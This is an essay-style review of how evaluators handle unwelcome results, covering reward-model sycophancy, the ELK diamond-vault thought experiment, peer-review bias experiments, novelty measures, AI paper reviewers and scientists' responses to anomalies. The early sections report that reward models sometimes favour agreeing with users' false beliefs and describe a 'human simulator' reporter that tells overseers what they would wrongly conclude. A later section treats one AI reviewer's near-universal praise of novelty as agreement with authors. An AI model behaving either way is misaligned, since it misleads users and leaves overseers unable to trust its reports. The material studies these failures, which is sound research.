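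Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with the user. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where it had scored higher, and correction more common on the rest.

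Optimization strengthens whatever tendency the reward already has, and on most of these prompts the reward favored the truth. The theory assumes unlimited ratings and perfect training, which no developer has, but the selection experiment used real reward models and found an effect in the predicted direction.

It is unclear how much of the lean comes from raters' own beliefs. Raters may share the user's misconception and find the correction implausible, or they may know the correction is right and still prefer the answer that sounds more supportive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs matter, the lean should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as in Anthropic's dataset, than when somebody else does, but they haven't tested this.

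### Reporting what the evaluator would believe

In principle, a model could learn to predict everything its evaluators believe and answer every question to match, which goes well beyond learning that they prefer agreement or doubt answers on a few subjects. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, describes this worst case.

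In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many complicated plans and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system must represent the trick somehow, since it predicts the video correctly. The developers therefore train an added part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases that people have watched and labelled.

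This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts into words what the system has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, the translator reports that it is gone, while the simulator reports that it is there.

If the people who label the training cases never make a mistake, the two reporters earn identical scores because they give identical answers in training. If the labelers do make mistakes, the simulator scores better. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. A perfect translator matches 980 labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. In each of those 20 cases, the labelers reject the translator's correct answer and reward the simulator for sharing their error. More training on the same labels makes the preference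 for the simulator clearer.

Leaving out the doubtful cases removes that advantage but only restores the tie. Christiano and colleagues also considered labels from people who know more than an ordinary observer, such as someone who had staged the theft. Those labels expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best-informed person available. They also considered labels from people assisted by AI, and again described a reporter that would match every label and still fail on a trick that neither the people nor their assistants understood.

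The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of them into families and gives counterexamples. One family relied on continuity, penalising a reporter whose answers jump when the truth hardly changes. For example, if a thief raises a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time, a human simulator's answer flips at the speed where people stop noticing, while the truth hardly changes. But the system may store its knowledge in a form where a tiny change, like inserting the word "not", reverses the meaning, and then an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

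These arguments show that training might produce a human simulator, not that it usually does. The Center looks for methods that work in every conceivable case, so it rejects a proposal that fails in even one contrived case. In practice, a translator might be simpler to learn than a simulator, because the system has already worked out what happened and a simulator also needs a detailed model of human error.

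Yue and Vance's models could still name the capitals they had learned to withhold, which is a mild form of the gap between what a model can say and what its grader rewards. But they weren't simulating their judges. A model doing that would have answered whenever its judge would have accepted the answer, and Llama withheld 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own strict judge would have accepted.

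## How peer reviewers treat contrary results and new ideas

Han and colleagues counted how many correct answers AI judges rejected. Nobody can do the same for the correct manuscripts a journal's referees reject, because a new scientific finding can rarely be checked against a known answer. Some researchers have instead written manuscripts with the same methods but different results, and sent each referee one version at random. If the referees who see one version rate its methods lower, the results are the likely reason.

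### Results that go against a referee's school

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney chose 75 referees from the guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for good work. Critics had recently argued that rewards can backfire. For example, a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles might lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this.

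The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question. For four weeks, one group of preschool children won toys for solving more puzzles, a second group could play with the puzzles but won nothing, and a third had no access to them. After a six-week break, all three groups could play with the puzzles again. In one version of the manuscript, the children who had won toys stayed more interested than those who had only played. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on these two groups' data, so that rewards appeared to reduce interest. Some referees got a manuscript with no results, and the rest got ambiguous results, which Mahoney interpreted in the discussion as either for or against the behaviourist view.

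Mahoney received 67 reviews. The ratings in the table run from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means reject, 2 means accept after major revisions, and 4 means accept after minor ones.

| Version | Methodology | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Contrary results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |
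| Mixed results, agreeable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| Mixed results, contrary discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 |

Referees who read contrary results scored the methods much lower than referees who read agreeable results, although the methods were identical. One referee in the first group complained of "so many problems with this paper", while one in the second called it "a very fine study". The manuscript without results scored about as well overall as the agreeable one, so the difference came mainly from referees marking down contrary results. Manuscripts with ambiguous results scored lowest, whichever way the discussion interpreted the results, so the referees evidently wanted results to be clear as well as agreeable.

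One referee who read the version without results reacted in the opposite way, writing that the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children got worse, the outcome behaviourists denied. Some referees value contrary results because they are news.

The error in the last column was an accident. Mahoney had not noticed that the manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Referees who saw results also saw a table listing 12 children. Those who disliked the results did the better job of refereeing, because they were much more likely to catch the mistake.

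Part of the gap between the methodology ratings of 4.2 and 2.4 may come from how closely the referees looked for faults, as with Edwards and Smith's students, and not from a separate decision to mark the study down. Ten of the 14 referees who read contrary results found a real fault in the procedure, and a referee who finds a fault should lower the score.

The groups were so small that if one more referee had noticed the error in the agreeable version, the difference in detection would not have been statistically significant. In the mixed versions, referees instead caught the error more often when the discussion agreed with them. The true methodology gap, measured at 1.8 points, could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.5. (Mahoney printed a range of 0.34 to 3.78, but it is centred on the test statistic instead of the difference.) The evidence is firmer for the recommendations and the ratings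 of scientific contribution, which varied between the five groups by more than chance would easily explain.

Individual referees also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they expected their recommendations to agree at about 0.72, but the actual figure was 0.30. For methodology it was 0.03. Because referees vary this much, the bias appears only in averages over many of them, and an author whose contrary paper gets a bad review usually can't tell whether the referee was biased or just hard to please.

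Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. Some may not have been convinced behaviourists, but that would tend to shrink the difference, because Mahoney assigned the versions at random. A more serious problem is that all the referees came from one school. If the contrary results simply looked odd, referees from the other school might have marked them down too.

### Scientists on both sides of a dispute

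*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes the first of Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiments, in which he gave advanced graduate students in the sciences weak or strong beliefs about two invented issues, then showed them studies of high or low quality. The students judged studies more favorably when the results agreed with their new beliefs, especially when those beliefs were strong. Because Koehler had created the beliefs himself, he did not have to guess what the students believed, and the strength of a belief could not come from years of loyalty to a school of thought.

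The second experiment used working scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception. Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, reports that Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and that 38% of the parapsychologists (about 74) and 30% of the sceptics (about 39) replied. Most of those who replied read about an invented "ganzfeld" experiment, in which one person tries to send an image by thought to another person in a state of mild sensory deprivation. Different versions described the experiment as a success or a failure, with good or bad methods. The good methods included, for example, more care in choosing targets at random and keeping the sender and receiver apart.

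Both camps rated the study more highly when its result suited them, so each preferred the result that the other marked down. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation of Mahoney's finding.

The sceptics showed the larger effect. MacCoun calls this intriguing, but Ersby notes that the difference between the camps was only marginally significant. A real difference would not be surprising, because many sceptics are almost certain that extrasensory perception doesn't exist, and Koehler's students also showed a larger effect when they held stronger beliefs. The sceptics still paid attention to the methods. In their written comments they criticised the good study less than the bad one, while parapsychologists criticised both equally.

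In both experiments, beliefs affected general ratings, such as overall methodological quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. General ratings leave more room for a referee's impression because they aren't tied to a definite detail, such as how the experimenters chose their targets.

### When a lower rating is rational

Koehler argued that this pattern might be defensible under Bayes' rule. A referee can reasonably lose trust in a study with an unlikely result, just as the evaluator lost trust in the laboratory that reported success with the cancer drug.

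Suppose a well-run study gets the right answer 95% of the time and a badly run one 60% of the time, and the referee at first thinks the two kinds equally likely. The table shows the probability the referee should give to the study being well run after learning only its result.

| Referee's confidence in own view | Result agrees | Result disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 53% | 46% |
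| 90% | 60% | 25% |
| 99% | 61% | 13% |

A referee with no opinion has no reason to rate the two results differently. The gap between the ratings should widen as the referee's confidence grows, as Koehler found with the students. Most of the widening comes from lower ratings for results that contradict the referee's opinion. Results that support it gain only a little, because a confident referee already expected them.

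But this argument applies only to faults that the referee can't see. If the manuscript explains exactly how the experimenters chose the targets, and the procedure is sound, an unwelcome result doesn't make that procedure worse. It can still suggest that somebody failed to follow the procedure or made an unrecorded mistake. The argument therefore fits Koehler's finding that beliefs moved the general ratings more than the specific ones. It does much less to justify lowering the mark for a procedure the referee can see.

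Koehler also set out arguments against judging science this way. Scientists themselves say they shouldn't do it. MacCoun cites Koehler's evidence that they endorse the traditional norms of science, which include setting personal prejudices aside. MacCoun also describes the prior in a Bayesian analysis as "an open door to personal bias", because the analysis accepts whatever prior the referee brings.

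When a referee and an editor both judge a paper, they can count the same doubt twice, even if neither makes a mistake alone. Suppose a perfectly rational referee tells the editor that the methods are probably weak, and believes this only because the result is so unlikely. The editor, who also finds the result unlikely, discounts it for that reason and again for the weak methods. An editor can avoid this double counting only by knowing which criticisms the referee would have made whatever the result.

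MacCoun describes a second way in which rational people can treat contrary results more strictly. A referee has to turn a degree of belief into a verdict, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be:

threshold = cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If publishing a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold for publishing is a 50% chance that the claim is true. If publishing a false claim is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and a journal would reject a claim it considers 70% likely to be true.

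As MacCoun points out, a high threshold can justify a different verdict but not a different view of how strong the evidence is. The harsher recommendations from Mahoney's referees could reflect a policy about which mistakes to avoid, but no such policy explains why they gave the same methods 2.4 instead of 4.2. The lower rating must come from suspicion of hidden faults, a closer search for visible ones, or bias. We can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed, because Mahoney did not ask the referees how sure they were that rewards do no harm.

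### Treatments that referees don't believe in

Practitioners of alternative medicine often complain that orthodox journals dismiss their work. Resch, Ernst and Garrow tested this in *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy* (2000). They wrote a short, methodologically sound report of an invented appetite suppressant trial. In one version the remedy was hydroxycitrate, an orthodox drug, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. They sent the two versions to 398 reviewers and received 141 assessments.

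The journalist Geoff Watts reported that reviewers of the homeopathic version gave it a significantly lower score for importance. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median was 67 for the drug version and 57 for the sulphur version. But the reviewers also rated eight features of the paper, including its methodology and reliability, and none of those ratings differed significantly between the two versions. Watts thought the reviewers of the homeopathic version had followed "a gut dislike" after failing to find anything specific to criticise.

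More charitably, reviewers who doubt a conclusion but give its methods full credit have let their doubt count against the claim only once, without also marking down the evidence. On this reading, they behaved better than Mahoney's referees. A low mark is still odd, because the lowest point on the scale was "trivial even if true". If homeopathic sulphur really did suppress appetite, the finding would be far more important than the same finding about another drug. Reviewers who gave it a low mark seem to have rated how likely the claim was to be true, rather than how much it would matter if it were.

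In *Biased Reviewers?*, Green objected that Ernst had not considered whether there was any rational basis for using the unconventional treatment. This is a fair objection to the word "bias", because comparing the scores of two treatments with very different prior plausibility can't show whether the ten-point gap was too large.

Garrow was surprised the gap was so small. He told Watts that a methodologically sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of acceptance in an orthodox journal, and that journals publish few such trials because few people do them.

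Other experiments have used topics most psychologists regard as disreputable. Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) used abstracts about astrology in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, and took the results as further evidence of confirmation bias among psychologists. In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, 100 people with a background in psychology each read one of two almost identical abstracts, which presented the same findings as either neuroscience or parapsychology. Those who read the neuroscience version rated the findings as stronger and more reliable. Readers who believed less in paranormal phenomena gave the parapsychology abstract lower ratings.

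An abstract gives a reader little to judge except its conclusion, so experiments that use only abstracts probably overstate the effect on referees who have the whole paper. Resch and colleagues gave reviewers a complete short report, and the ratings of its individual features varied little.

### The preference for positive results

In medical research, a positive result usually means one that finds a difference, such as one between a drug and a placebo. Referees tend to prefer positive results, and this preference is easy to confuse with a dislike of being contradicted.

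In 2010, Emerson, Warme and colleagues worked with two orthopaedic journals to test whether reviewers favour positive results. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers received one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version. Reviewers of the positive version also gave the methods a higher score, 8.24 out of 10 compared with 7.53, although the methods sections were identical.

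The researchers had planted errors in both versions, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that showed no difference and 0.41 in the positive one. Mahoney had found a similar result with an accidental typing error, but with 26 referees instead of 210. The larger trial makes it much more believable that referees read a paper more closely when its results disappoint them.

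The preference seems weaker in some settings. Elson, Huff and Utz added an invented abstract to the real submissions to a psychology conference in 2015. Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the 127 reviewers scored it about one point out of ten higher when its result was statistically significant, with a P value of 0.039. Elson and colleagues thought this difference too small to greatly affect which abstracts the conference accepted. The organisers were unusually keen on open science, so their reviewers may have been more open than most to null results. The reviewers showed no preference between an original study and a replication, which is weak evidence that they did not reward novelty for its own sake.

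A bias toward positive results is different from a bias against surprising ones, because a positive result can be either expected or surprising. Both of Mahoney's clear-cut versions reported that rewards had made a difference, so both were positive in the medical sense. The referees objected to the direction of the difference. A report that an allergy drug slows cancer is positive and surprising, so a referee with both biases would have one reason to favor it and one to reject it. A large trial finding that a popular operation does no good is negative and surprising, so both biases would count against it.

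Referees can also have good reasons to prefer positive results. A study that finds no difference may have included too few people to detect one, which makes it weak evidence about whether the treatment works. But referees can check the size of the study, and Emerson and colleagues kept the design the same in both versions.

Koehler found a wider gap between agreeable and disagreeable studies among the sceptics than among the parapsychologists. A liking for positive results doesn't explain this, because it would have widened the gap for the parapsychologists, who wanted the ganzfeld experiment to succeed, and narrowed it for the sceptics, who wanted it to fail.

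### Novel grant proposals

Scientists also complain that reviewers reject new ideas, whether or not they contradict anything. To study this for *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers at a leading medical school score 150 grant proposals. Each researcher read 15 proposals chosen at random, which produced 2,130 scores.

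They described each proposal with standard medical keywords and measured its novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared in earlier research. A proposal with ten keywords has 45 pairs, so if nine of those pairs were new, its novelty would be 20%.

Highly novel proposals got lower scores. An earlier version of the study estimated the penalty at 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty, or about seven places in a ranking of 150. Worries about feasibility explained less than half of it. Researchers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. They may know more about what can go wrong there and so find more faults in the same amount of time.

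The random assignment makes the finding about closeness fairly secure, because researchers close to a proposal's topic and researchers far from it scored the same proposals. The finding about novelty is less secure, because it compares different proposals, and the most novel ones may also have been worse in other ways. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for quality as well as they could, but nobody knows which of the 150 projects would have succeeded. Reviewers could have been right to give novel proposals lower scores if those ideas were less likely to work.

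### Novel journal articles

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is novel research worth doing?* They studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. Manuscripts in the top fifth for novelty were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the bottom fifth.

They measured novelty by the journals that a manuscript cites, using a method that Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced in 2013. For each pair of journals in the reference list, the method compares how often other papers cite the two together with how often this would happen by chance:

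z = (actual number − number expected by chance) / standard deviation

If two journals would appear together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, but actually appear together 70 times, z is −3 and the pair is unusual. If they appear together 250 times, z is 15 and the pair is conventional. Teplitskiy and colleagues ranked each manuscript's pairs from most to least conventional. They measured novelty by the pair nine-tenths of the way down the ranking and conventionality by the middle pair.

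A manuscript can score high on both novelty and conventionality if it adds a few unusual combinations to a conventional base. Journals favored both qualities, but conventionality more. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an advantage of 16.3 percentage points over the least conventional fifth.

The preference for novelty may have come more from editors than from referees. Among manuscripts with similar referee recommendations, editors were 7.0 percentage points more likely to accept those in the most novel fifth than those in the least novel fifth. The data are also observational, and stronger research groups might write more novel papers. Journals would then accept more novel papers even if referees penalised novelty somewhat.

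Authors also try to make their work look novel. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, compared the introductions of 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* with the reviewers' published comments, again using Uzzi's measure of novelty. Among highly novel papers, those with strong promotional language received more favourable comments. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about those with such language. So reviewers don't simply accept authors' claims of novelty. But the journal had accepted all of these papers, so the comments can't show how reviewers treated new work that it rejected.

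### Whether the measures explain the conflict

The two measures of novelty differ in a way that could explain much of the disagreement. Boudreau and colleagues measured how much of a proposal was new. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how unusual a manuscript's more unusual combinations were, even if there were only a few of them. Suppose two papers each make 100 combinations, and that the unusual ones have never appeared before:

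| | 15 unusual, 85 routine | 60 unusual, 40 routine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new combinations | 15% | 60% |
| Combination nine-tenths of the way down | Unusual | Unusual |
| Middle combination | Routine | Unusual |

These papers could get the same novelty score on the journal measure, while one would score four times as high as the other on the proposal measure. The paper with 60 unusual combinations would also score low on conventionality, the quality that journals rewarded most. Reviewers may therefore like a few new combinations in otherwise familiar work and dislike work that is new throughout, which would make both findings correct.

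Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) used a third measure in *Bias against novelty in science*. They looked for pairs of cited journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields:

novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

A paper with two new pairs, whose similarities are 0.8 and 0.1, scores (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.1) = 1.1. Like the measure for proposals, this score rises as a paper makes more new combinations. The result was also similar. Among research articles from 2001, novel papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors (the average number of recent citations per article) than comparable papers without new combinations.

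The measures are unlikely to explain everything. A proposal describes work not yet done, while a manuscript has results that a referee can inspect. The proposals were medical, and most of the manuscripts were about biology or physics. Authors also choose where to send a paper, and those with adventurous work may aim for *Cell* because its editors want it, or avoid a famous journal because they expect a rejection. Researchers could separate the effect of the measures from these other differences by scoring one set of manuscripts by all three measures and then comparing the referees' ratings.

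None of these measures captures how surprising a paper's findings are, which is what matters for a plausibility check. A paper that overturned its field's central finding would score as conventional on all three if it cited only the field's usual journals and used only its usual keywords. A paper that applied a standard statistical method to an unlikely subject might score as very novel even if it found what everybody expected.

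### Rejected papers and late recognition

Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers take longer to gain recognition. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the 1% most cited over the first three years, but more likely over 15 years. The extra citations came mainly from other fields, while the papers' home fields cited them no more than usual. This resembles Boudreau's finding that researchers are hardest on work close to their own.

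A new idea may gain recognition slowly because scientists doubt it at first, or because they accept it at once but need several years to find a use for it. Citation counts look the same in either case. Slow recognition penalises authors if a funder judges them by their citations over three years, even when no evaluator has doubted anything they wrote.

In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which eventually appeared somewhere. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, and editors had turned away 12 of those without sending them to referees.

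These journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, so missing all 14 is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it sounds. If they had picked the same number of papers at random from the 808, they would still have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Overall, their judgement was better than chance. Papers that editors rejected immediately went on to get fewer citations than papers they sent to referees, and papers with lower referee scores got fewer than papers with higher ones. The evidence suggests that these evaluators could tell weak papers from decent ones but had no special ability to spot the most influential.

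Siler and colleagues counted citations but did not measure how far each paper contradicted what its editors believed, so their study doesn't show that editors rejected the 14 papers for being surprising. An editor may reject a sound paper because it seems too specialised, and some authors improve a paper after a rejection. A frequently cited paper can also turn out to be wrong.

### AI reviewers and novelty

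AI systems now write or help write many reviews. Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, cite estimates that 17% to 21% of reviews at recent leading machine learning conferences involved help from a language model. One large conference gave every main-track submission an AI review in 2026.

Loc and colleagues compared five AI reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 papers from three machine learning conferences. A language model extracted every statement about novelty from the reviews and recorded whether each one described the work as novel. The AI system SEA described the work as novel in 83% of its statements, human reviewers in 62%, and DeepReview, another AI system, in 41%. DeepReview described the work as not novel in 21% of its statements and left the matter unclear in 35%.

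Loc and colleagues take SEA's high figure as a sign that it tends to agree with authors. Authors nearly always present their work as new, so an AI reviewer can endorse its novelty by repeating the paper's claims, much as a chatbot can please users by agreeing with them. DeepReview was the only one of the five systems that searched the literature, which may have made it more cautious. SEA and DeepReview also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that searching was the reason.

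It is hard to tell which of them judged novelty best. Loc and colleagues searched for earlier papers and scored each statement by how well those papers supported it, from −2 for no support to 2 for full support, then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. SEA scored 0.854, human reviewers 0.802 and DeepReview 0.769. But the method favours a reviewer who calls everything novel, because "this is novel" gets credit if the search finds no similar earlier paper, while "this is not novel" gets full credit only if the search finds the particular paper that came first.

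This is also the weakest part of the benchmark. Only 42% of the statements the language model extracted were judgements about novelty. The search recovered 34% of the works reviewers had cited, and experts thought the evidence sufficient for 17% of the statements. For more than half of the reviews, the supposed earlier literature included the paper under review. Removing that paper lowered every system's score by 0.064 to 0.074, which is more than SEA's lead over the human reviewers. SEA came first with all three language models that Loc and colleagues used for scoring, but all three relied on the same faulty search. The percentages of statements that call work novel depend on the extraction but not on the search.

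Loc and colleagues also report a result that bears on how hard reviewers look for faults. They pooled the faults that any reviewer, human or AI, had found in a paper and checked each against the manuscript. Human reviewers found on average 31% of the serious faults, and the share they found was 4.9 percentage points higher in papers the conference rejected than in papers it accepted. For the AI systems, the share hardly differed between the two groups.

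Emerson's reviewers also found more errors in a paper they liked less, but in this case finding more errors could have made them more likely to reject it. If the difference arose because people search harder for errors in papers they already doubt, an AI reviewer that searches every paper equally hard would be fairer to surprising results. It might still judge those results badly. Dycke and Gurevych concluded in 2025 that automatic reviewers failed to detect faulty reasoning in research papers, and a reviewer that can't follow an argument must judge its conclusion mostly by how plausible it seems. The systems in both comparisons are older than the best current models, which may do better.

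A reviewer can also call a paper novel without believing its results, so SEA could rate nearly every paper as novel and still mark down the few whose results contradict what it learned in training. Repeating Mahoney's experiment would test this directly. A researcher could swap the labels on two curves, have the same AI system review both versions in separate sessions, and compare the scores for methodology. Mahoney had to give each version to different people, because a referee who saw both would have noticed the swap.

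## How scientists respond to anomalies

An anomaly is an observation that contradicts the accepted theory. A referee usually sees one in a finished manuscript and gives a single verdict, but scientists who find one in their own work can look again. Psychologists have studied how many times people need to look before they believe what they see.

### Red spades and black hearts

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. They showed each card for 10 milliseconds at first, then lengthened the exposure in steps, up to one second, until the student named the card correctly twice in a row.

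Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise altered ones. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but after a full second they still failed to recognise about 10% of the altered ones.

All but one of the students at some point reported an altered card as a normal one. They saw the red six of spades as an ordinary six of spades, or as a six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students saw an in-between colour, such as purple or brown, on the red altered cards. Others became completely confused. One, shown a red spade for 300 milliseconds, said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!"

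Taking four times as long to recognize a red spade as a normal card may be reasonable, although Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they don't expect. Suppose each extra moment of viewing multiplies the odds on the right answer by the same factor. A card that needs evidence of 10,000 to 1 then takes four times as long as a card that needs 10 to 1, because 10,000 is four tens multiplied together. Red spades are rare enough outside the laboratory to justify requiring that much more evidence.

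The students also adjusted quickly. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognise an altered card when it came first, 230 after they had recognised one, and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards didn't help. This is roughly what we would expect if each altered card raised the students' prior probability of seeing another. The students who still misread a card after looking at it for a second are harder to defend. Horner and Tung re-examined the experiment in 2011 and called their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities." FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

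### Why Kuhn thought resistance useful

The historian Thomas Kuhn made the card experiment famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that scientists in a mature field work within a paradigm, a shared theory with its methods and model problems. He thought they notice what doesn't fit the paradigm slowly and with difficulty, as the students did. His chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* gives the example of Joseph Priestley, who collected oxygen in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide, a gas he already knew. A year later Priestley decided it was ordinary air with something removed.

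Kuhn thought this slowness was partly useful. Scientists who dropped a theory at the first misfit would never work it out in detail, and only a detailed theory gives predictions precise enough to reveal an anomaly. Resistance also means that scientists check an anomaly thoroughly before they give up a theory because of it.

In *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*, Bokulich and Bocchi describe Kuhn's joke that there is a further law of physics, by which "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". In Kuhn's experience, these anomalies disappear on closer scrutiny "in overwhelming proportion", because scientists find a fault in an instrument or an approximation nobody had noticed. The size of discrepancy that counts as an anomaly also varies by field. Kuhn noted that specialists in spectra expected theory and measurement to agree to six or eight digits, while in the theory of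 stellar brightness, agreement within a factor of ten was often good enough.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should try to refute their theories. In "Normal Science and its Dangers", his reply to Kuhn in Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he agreed that the uncritical scientist Kuhn described existed, but thought such scientists were a danger to science. Still, his view was closer to Kuhn's than the title suggests. He did not count a theory as refuted until someone had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it, and he granted that a theory needs some stubborn defenders for its strength to be tested. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, argues that Kuhn's scientists aren't dogmatic, because they have good reasons for their commitment to the paradigm and handle anomalies pragmatically.

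That leaves the question of how long scientists should keep a theory that faces anomalies. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who tried to combine the two views, divided a theory into a hard core, which its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of lesser assumptions, which they adjust to deal with anomalies. He considered an adjustment progress if it predicts something new that turns out to be true, and a theory in decline if its supporters keep adjusting it only to explain away failures.

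Lakatos's rule is hard to apply at the time, as the cases of Uranus and Mercury show. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. Observers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from Newtonian predictions, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. But an astronomer in 1859 had good reason to expect the response that had worked for Uranus to work again. Lakatos's rule would count against Vulcan after enough failed searches, but it doesn't specify how many are enough.

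### Seven responses to contrary data

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) sorted responses to anomalous data into seven kinds, using examples from the history of science and from classrooms. Several of the examples concern the physicist Luis Alvarez, who reported in 1980 that a layer of rock from the time of the dinosaurs' extinction contained far more iridium than expected, and argued that the iridium came from the impact of a meteor or comet.

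| Response | Example | Accepts the data? | Changes the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | At a conference on mass extinctions that Alvarez attended, nobody mentioned iridium | No | No |
| Reject the data | Astronomers blamed Galileo's telescope for what he saw through it | No | No |
| Exclude the data from the theory's subject | For decades, specialists in each field could treat the jiggling of tiny particles in water as another field's problem | Undecided | No |
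| Put the data aside for later | Physicists assumed that Newton's theory would one day account for Mercury | Yes | No |
| Reinterpret the data | Geologists suggested that the iridium had seeped down from limestone above | Yes | No |
| Change a minor part of the theory | An opponent of Galileo granted that the moon had mountains, but set them inside a perfectly smooth crystal sphere | Yes | Slightly |
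| Change the theory | Chemists who had opposed Lavoisier's oxygen theory came over to it one by one | Yes | Yes |

Chinn and Brewer (1998) later tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and added an eighth response, saying that one isn't sure whether the data are valid.

Students respond in much the same ways. When a teacher showed one class that steel wool gets heavier as it burns, several pupils said that he had rigged the balance. In a university chemistry laboratory, 45% of students whose correct results contradicted their beliefs attributed the results to error, and nearly half of those could offer only a vague explanation or none.

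The table does not rank the responses from worst to best. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who wrote that anyone who dismisses all claims of great new discoveries "will be right 95% of the time". Such a person also rejects every true claim, but may still be following the odds. If 5% of announced discoveries are real, the odds against a new one are 19 to 1. A second, independent report from a laboratory as good as the one that tested the cancer drug has a likelihood ratio of 19, which would bring the claim only to even odds.

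Michael Gorman asked people to discover a hidden rule and told them that any result had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often assumed that the results contradicting their guess were the wrong ones. That assumption is defensible when someone has strong evidence for a rule, but not when they have just guessed it.

### When scientists stop blaming the method

Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist, sat in on the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues analysed 12 of these meetings in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004). The scientists discussed 417 results, of which 223 (53%) were not what they had predicted.

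| | Blamed the method | Reconsidered the theory |
|---|---|---|
| When an unexpected result first appeared (223 results) | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After it had appeared again (84 results) | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

A scientist who blamed the method would suggest, for example, that the incubator had been at the wrong temperature. In interviews, the scientists said they knew how often experiments go wrong for reasons like this. One repetition usually changed their minds. This fits Popper's demand for a reproducible effect better than it fits the idea that scientists can't see what they don't expect.

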